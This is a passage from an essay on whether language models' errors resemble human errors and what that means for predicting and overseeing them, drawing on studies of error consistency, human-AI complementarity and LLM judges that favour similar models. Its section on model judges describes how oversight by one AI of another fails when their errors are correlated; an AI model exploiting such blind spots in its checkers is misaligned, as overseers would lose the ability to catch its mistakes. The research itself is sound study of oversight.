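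The disagreement is about whether a non-human method is a defect in itself or a warning that the model may fail elsewhere. If it is a defect in itself, a model that adds from left to right is incompetent even if it never makes a mistake. That is hard to defend when the task has its own standard of correctness, as addition does. Millière and Rathkopf also argue that if the definition of a competence included the physical workings of a brain, no computer could have it, and experiments to test for it would be pointless.

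An unfamiliar method may be a warning, and experiments can show how seriously to take it. The most useful ones test a model on cases where its rule and the human rule give different answers. HANS did this, and the warning was justified. The figures for o3 also suggest that such a warning is justified, but they don't separate the effect of the rule from the difficulty of the puzzle.

A better experiment would combine the two ARC studies. Researchers could classify the rule a model states for each puzzle, as Beger and colleagues did, and then test that rule on ten or more new grids, as Mondorf and colleagues did. They would compare intended and unintended rules on puzzles of similar difficulty. If the unintended rules failed more often, that would be a good reason to distrust them. If they did equally well, any remaining objection would be to the method itself, which test scores could not resolve.

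People should take the same tests as models, under the same conditions. Giving people grids of digits would show whether they too start to use numerical patterns, and the potemkin tasks would show how often someone who can define a concept fails to apply it.

Researchers can also look for a general procedure inside a model. Mondorf and colleagues found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar internal activity in Qwen3.5-27B, even when the puzzles looked different. They haven't shown that the model uses this similarity to solve the puzzles. They suggest testing this by pushing the model's internal activity towards one operation, such as recolouring. If the model then recoloured objects in many kinds of puzzle, that would be good evidence of a general procedure, whether or not people do anything similar.

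## Do human-like errors make models easier to predict and oversee?

A model can be competent even if its method is unfamiliar, but its users still need to know when it will fail. Ying and colleagues note that people already predict each other by imagining how another person would think. Human-like errors might therefore make a model's failures easier to predict, even if they don't make it more accurate.

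### What people infer from one right answer

Someone who watches a colleague solve a hard integral will trust her with long division. This inference is reliable because almost anyone who can solve the integral can also do long division. It is reliable for a language model only if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the model.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the human generalisation function. They imagine two models that do arithmetic perfectly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may conclude that it can do any mathematics.

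Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind. She gives the first model only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. She gives the second model all the questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms her as much as a right one helps her, the two models are equally useful to her. If it harms her more than that, the first model is more useful, even though the second can answer every question the first can.

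To study real inferences, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 tasks. They then trained BERT to predict when people would change their minds and used its predictions to estimate what people would expect of eight language models.

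A model scored well if people would be confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about the ones it got wrong. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely to be right than wrong. For users who need to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest (0.392).

That reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score almost entirely reflects people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. That average was nearly the same for all eight models. The score also doesn't count how many errors a model makes, and GPT-4 could answer more questions than the others. The result shows that people would be no better at guessing where GPT-4 fails than where the other models fail, which is a problem when mistakes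 have serious consequences, but it doesn't show that they would encounter more mistakes by using GPT-4.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from three families on sums, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. It rated each question's difficulty by the percentage of people expected to get it wrong. Models generally did worse on questions that people find harder, so human difficulty helped predict model errors.

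But to be safe, users had to keep checking answers at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, and still failed some very easy ones. Science was the only area where it was nearly perfect on everything up to medium difficulty.

An early model that failed at every sum was at least predictable, and people didn't rely on it for arithmetic. A model that can add 50-digit numbers but sometimes gets 3,913 + 92 wrong is more likely to mislead people. The later models also stopped avoiding questions they couldn't answer, and often gave plausible wrong answers instead. Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the answers, and the checkers reliably caught errors only in easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify.

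These models date from 2020 to 2023, and current ones are far more capable, but researchers keep finding similar gaps. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes famous puzzles rewritten to be trivial. Models that reasoned before answering still failed on easy problems, partly because of statistical shortcuts. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Tests like these focus on weak spots, so they don't show how often ordinary users would encounter such failures.

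An occasional strange failure can matter more than its frequency suggests. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if users can't tell where it is reliable. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that developers should care about how systems fail as well as how often, and aim for failures that people can anticipate.

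### Expecting machines to be like people

People seem to expect models to struggle with the same questions they do, even when the models don't. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 414 questions from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found each question. Yet people asked to predict its results expected it to do worse on the questions that people find hard, and they lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy question than when it failed a hard one. Zhou and colleagues did find a relationship between accuracy and human difficulty, perhaps because their questions covered a much wider range, including sums of up to 100 digits.

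Other experiments had similar results. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this.

Strange mistakes also reduce trust. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real errors made by a parenting-advice chatbot. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, answers about where to install the seat and about baby food are both useless, but the second is much stranger. After seeing strange errors, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after seeing equally useless but more understandable ones. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic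 train operation* (2025), an AI system had to spot people near railway tracks. Its rating fell by about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when the person was easy to see.

The people rating the train system may have had good reason to rate it lower, because an obvious miss suggests the system could fail anywhere. The parents had less reason, since most of the chatbot's answers were very useful. A model with human-like errors would keep their trust more easily, but a bad model with understandable errors might keep it too.

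### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and a person checks it by answering them all herself. Each gets 10% wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 10% of 10% of the questions, which is 10. If they make exactly the same errors, both will be wrong on 100.

Real pairs of observers usually fall between these extremes. If two observers are each right 90% of the time, the share of questions that both get wrong is 0.01 + 0.09κ, where κ is their error consistency. The middle rows of the table use the κ values from the cue-conflict pictures, which were 0.07 between ResNet-50 and people and 0.33 between two people.

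| Overlap in errors | Both wrong | Only one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 180 |
| Like ResNet-50 and a person | 16 | 168 |
| Like two people | 40 | 120 |
| Identical | 100 | 0 |

When only the model or only the checker is wrong, their answers differ, so the checker knows to look again. Independent errors therefore create more work, with 180 disagreements to settle, but few errors stay hidden. A checker who made the same errors as the model would agree with it on every question, which might look like proof that the model was right.

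The table overstates how well checking works in practice in one way, because people often read a model's answer before forming their own view, and a persuasive answer can mislead them. It understates it in another, because two observers who are both wrong may give different wrong answers, and the disagreement would also alert them.

Models and people share some errors. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave questions about everyday causal reasoning to 142 people and 46 language models. People averaged 71%, and models tended to fail on the same questions as people did.

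Shared errors are predictable only to people who know where human judgment goes wrong. Someone who knows she is bad at long sums can guess that a human-like model will be bad at them too. But someone who accepts an invalid argument because its conclusion, that roses are flowers, is true doesn't know she has made a mistake. She will expect the model to judge the argument correctly, and when it makes the same mistake, she will agree with it.

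### Pairing people with machines

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2022) studied when a person and a machine do better together than two people or two machines. In the study, 145 people and five CNNs classified noisy pictures of things like bears and ovens. The people rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence of each pair, and the people never saw the machines' answers.

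A person and a machine often made the best pair, even when one was less accurate than the other. Their scores for the possible labels correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that people's errors resemble each other's more than they resemble any model's.

The theory behind the statistical model explains why the correlation matters. Think of each observer as receiving a signal about the right label, mixed with noise. If two observers are equally good, combining them multiplies the strength of the signal by

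√(2 / (1 + ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.7, a second observer strengthens the signal by about 8%. With 0.4, the gain is about 20%, and with 0 it is 41%. An observer who is perfectly correlated with the first adds nothing.

A machine's value as a partner also depends on its accuracy. Under the full formula, with correlations of 0.4 and 0.7, a machine whose signal is about a fifth weaker than a person's is still as good a partner as a second person. A machine much weaker than that is a worse partner, however different its errors are. In the experiment, AlexNet was sometimes too inaccurate to help more than a second person would.

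Steyvers and colleagues conclude that good AI advice should be accurate and as independent as possible of human judgment. They note that this conflicts with the aim of building models that imitate how people think. A hospital choosing among equally accurate detectors for a second reading of its X-rays should therefore prefer one whose mistakes differ from those of its radiologists.

### Language models that judge and teach each other

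Developers increasingly use language models to check other language models, and the checker and the model it checks can share errors too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a score called CAPA to measure how similar models are. CAPA works like error consistency, except that it counts two wrong answers as agreement only if the answers are the same, and it uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

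In one experiment, nine models judged whether answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions were right, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. The higher scores were partly deserved, because the more accurate models also tended to be more like the judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

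A model judging answers without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept mistakes it would make itself. Choosing a judge from another company doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because models from different companies can make similar mistakes.

Differences between models also helped when Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. On average, the stronger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although the weaker model's accuracy was only 79.2%. The gain was larger when the two models had made different errors before training. Differences in accuracy explained part of this, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers controlled for them (a correlation of −0.35 between error similarity and gain). This is probably because a weaker model with different errors can correctly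 label some questions that the stronger model would get wrong.

Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, models will become worse at checking each other just as people rely on them more. However, the models are old and the tests were multiple-choice. Nobody had made a model less similar while keeping its ability the same, so the experiments can't establish that similarity caused the biased judgments or the smaller gains.

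### Knowing when to rely on a model and catching its mistakes

Human-like errors can help a user decide when to rely on a model, but they make its mistakes harder for her to catch. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, the first on the 100 that people find hardest and the second on a random 100. The user can tell which questions are hard, so she can predict where the first model is likely to fail, but its wrong answers are harder for her to spot because she would get those questions wrong too.

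If she sends the hardest 200 questions to a specialist and trusts the model with the other 800, the first model makes no mistakes on those 800 and the second makes about 80. But if she uses the model for all 1,000 questions and checks each answer by working it out herself, she misses all 100 of the first model's errors and only about 10 of the second's.

Which model is better for her depends on how she will use it. A person who delegates tasks without reviewing the results needs to know in advance where the model will fail. An organisation that reviews every answer benefits more from a model whose errors differ from those its reviewers would make. Someone who does both would want a model that makes different errors from her own but gives her another way to tell when it might be wrong.

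### Predictable without being human-like

A reliable measure of confidence can make a model easier to oversee. A model's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A pneumonia detector that relies on a pattern no radiologist can see would be much easier to use if it gave each X-ray a calibrated probability. But calibration isn't enough, because a model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its user can't tell which answers to check.

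In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, combining only the labels chosen by a person and a machine gave the right answer 63.6% of the time on the noisiest pictures. Adding both of their confidence ratings raised this to 72.2%. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models.

Language models' confidence in their own abilities has been less dependable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate beforehand their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks. Most models' estimates separated the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance, but more capable models were less overconfident only in the Claude family, not in GPT or Llama. *SciPredict* (2026) had models predict the results of scientific experiments. Human experts' ratings of difficulty and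 feasibility distinguished the models' right predictions from their wrong ones, but the models' own confidence did not.

People can also predict a model's failures from its past results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each question on 18 scales that measure different demands. A separate program, called an assessor, uses these ratings to predict whether a model will succeed on new questions, including new kinds of task. The model doesn't have to resemble a person for this to work. For example, an assessor could in principle learn from a model's results that it is good at multivariable calculus but bad at single-variable calculus, provided the scales distinguish the two.

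A model can also decline questions outside its limits. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models to do this in medicine and other critical areas. This training would make models more predictable only if they declined the right questions, but the models Zhou and colleagues tested didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones.

People could also oversee a model by looking at explanations of its decisions, but they may not notice what the explanations reveal. In *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), 59 people rated a simulated AI system that judged whether someone near a railway was in danger. The system explained each decision by showing other pictures that it treated as similar. If these all had the same background, the system was probably using the background, which was irrelevant. A video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the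 system would fail on other pictures. Yet 40 of them rated the system about the same whether or not the background varied, 14 preferred the same background, and only 5 preferred varied ones.

Changing what users expect may work better. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people repeatedly chose between a human and an AI system to answer two kinds of mathematics question. The human was better at one kind (78% to 66%) and the AI system at the other (66% to 23%). After 60 choices with feedback, participants decided which to use for each kind from then on. When the AI system had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% chose it for both kinds. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% did, and the share who made the best choice for both kinds rose from 55% to 73%. The system's answers were no more human-like, but people who thought of it less as a person were better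 at learning where it failed. Unlike most users, however, participants saw questions colour-coded by kind and found out after every choice whether the answer was right.
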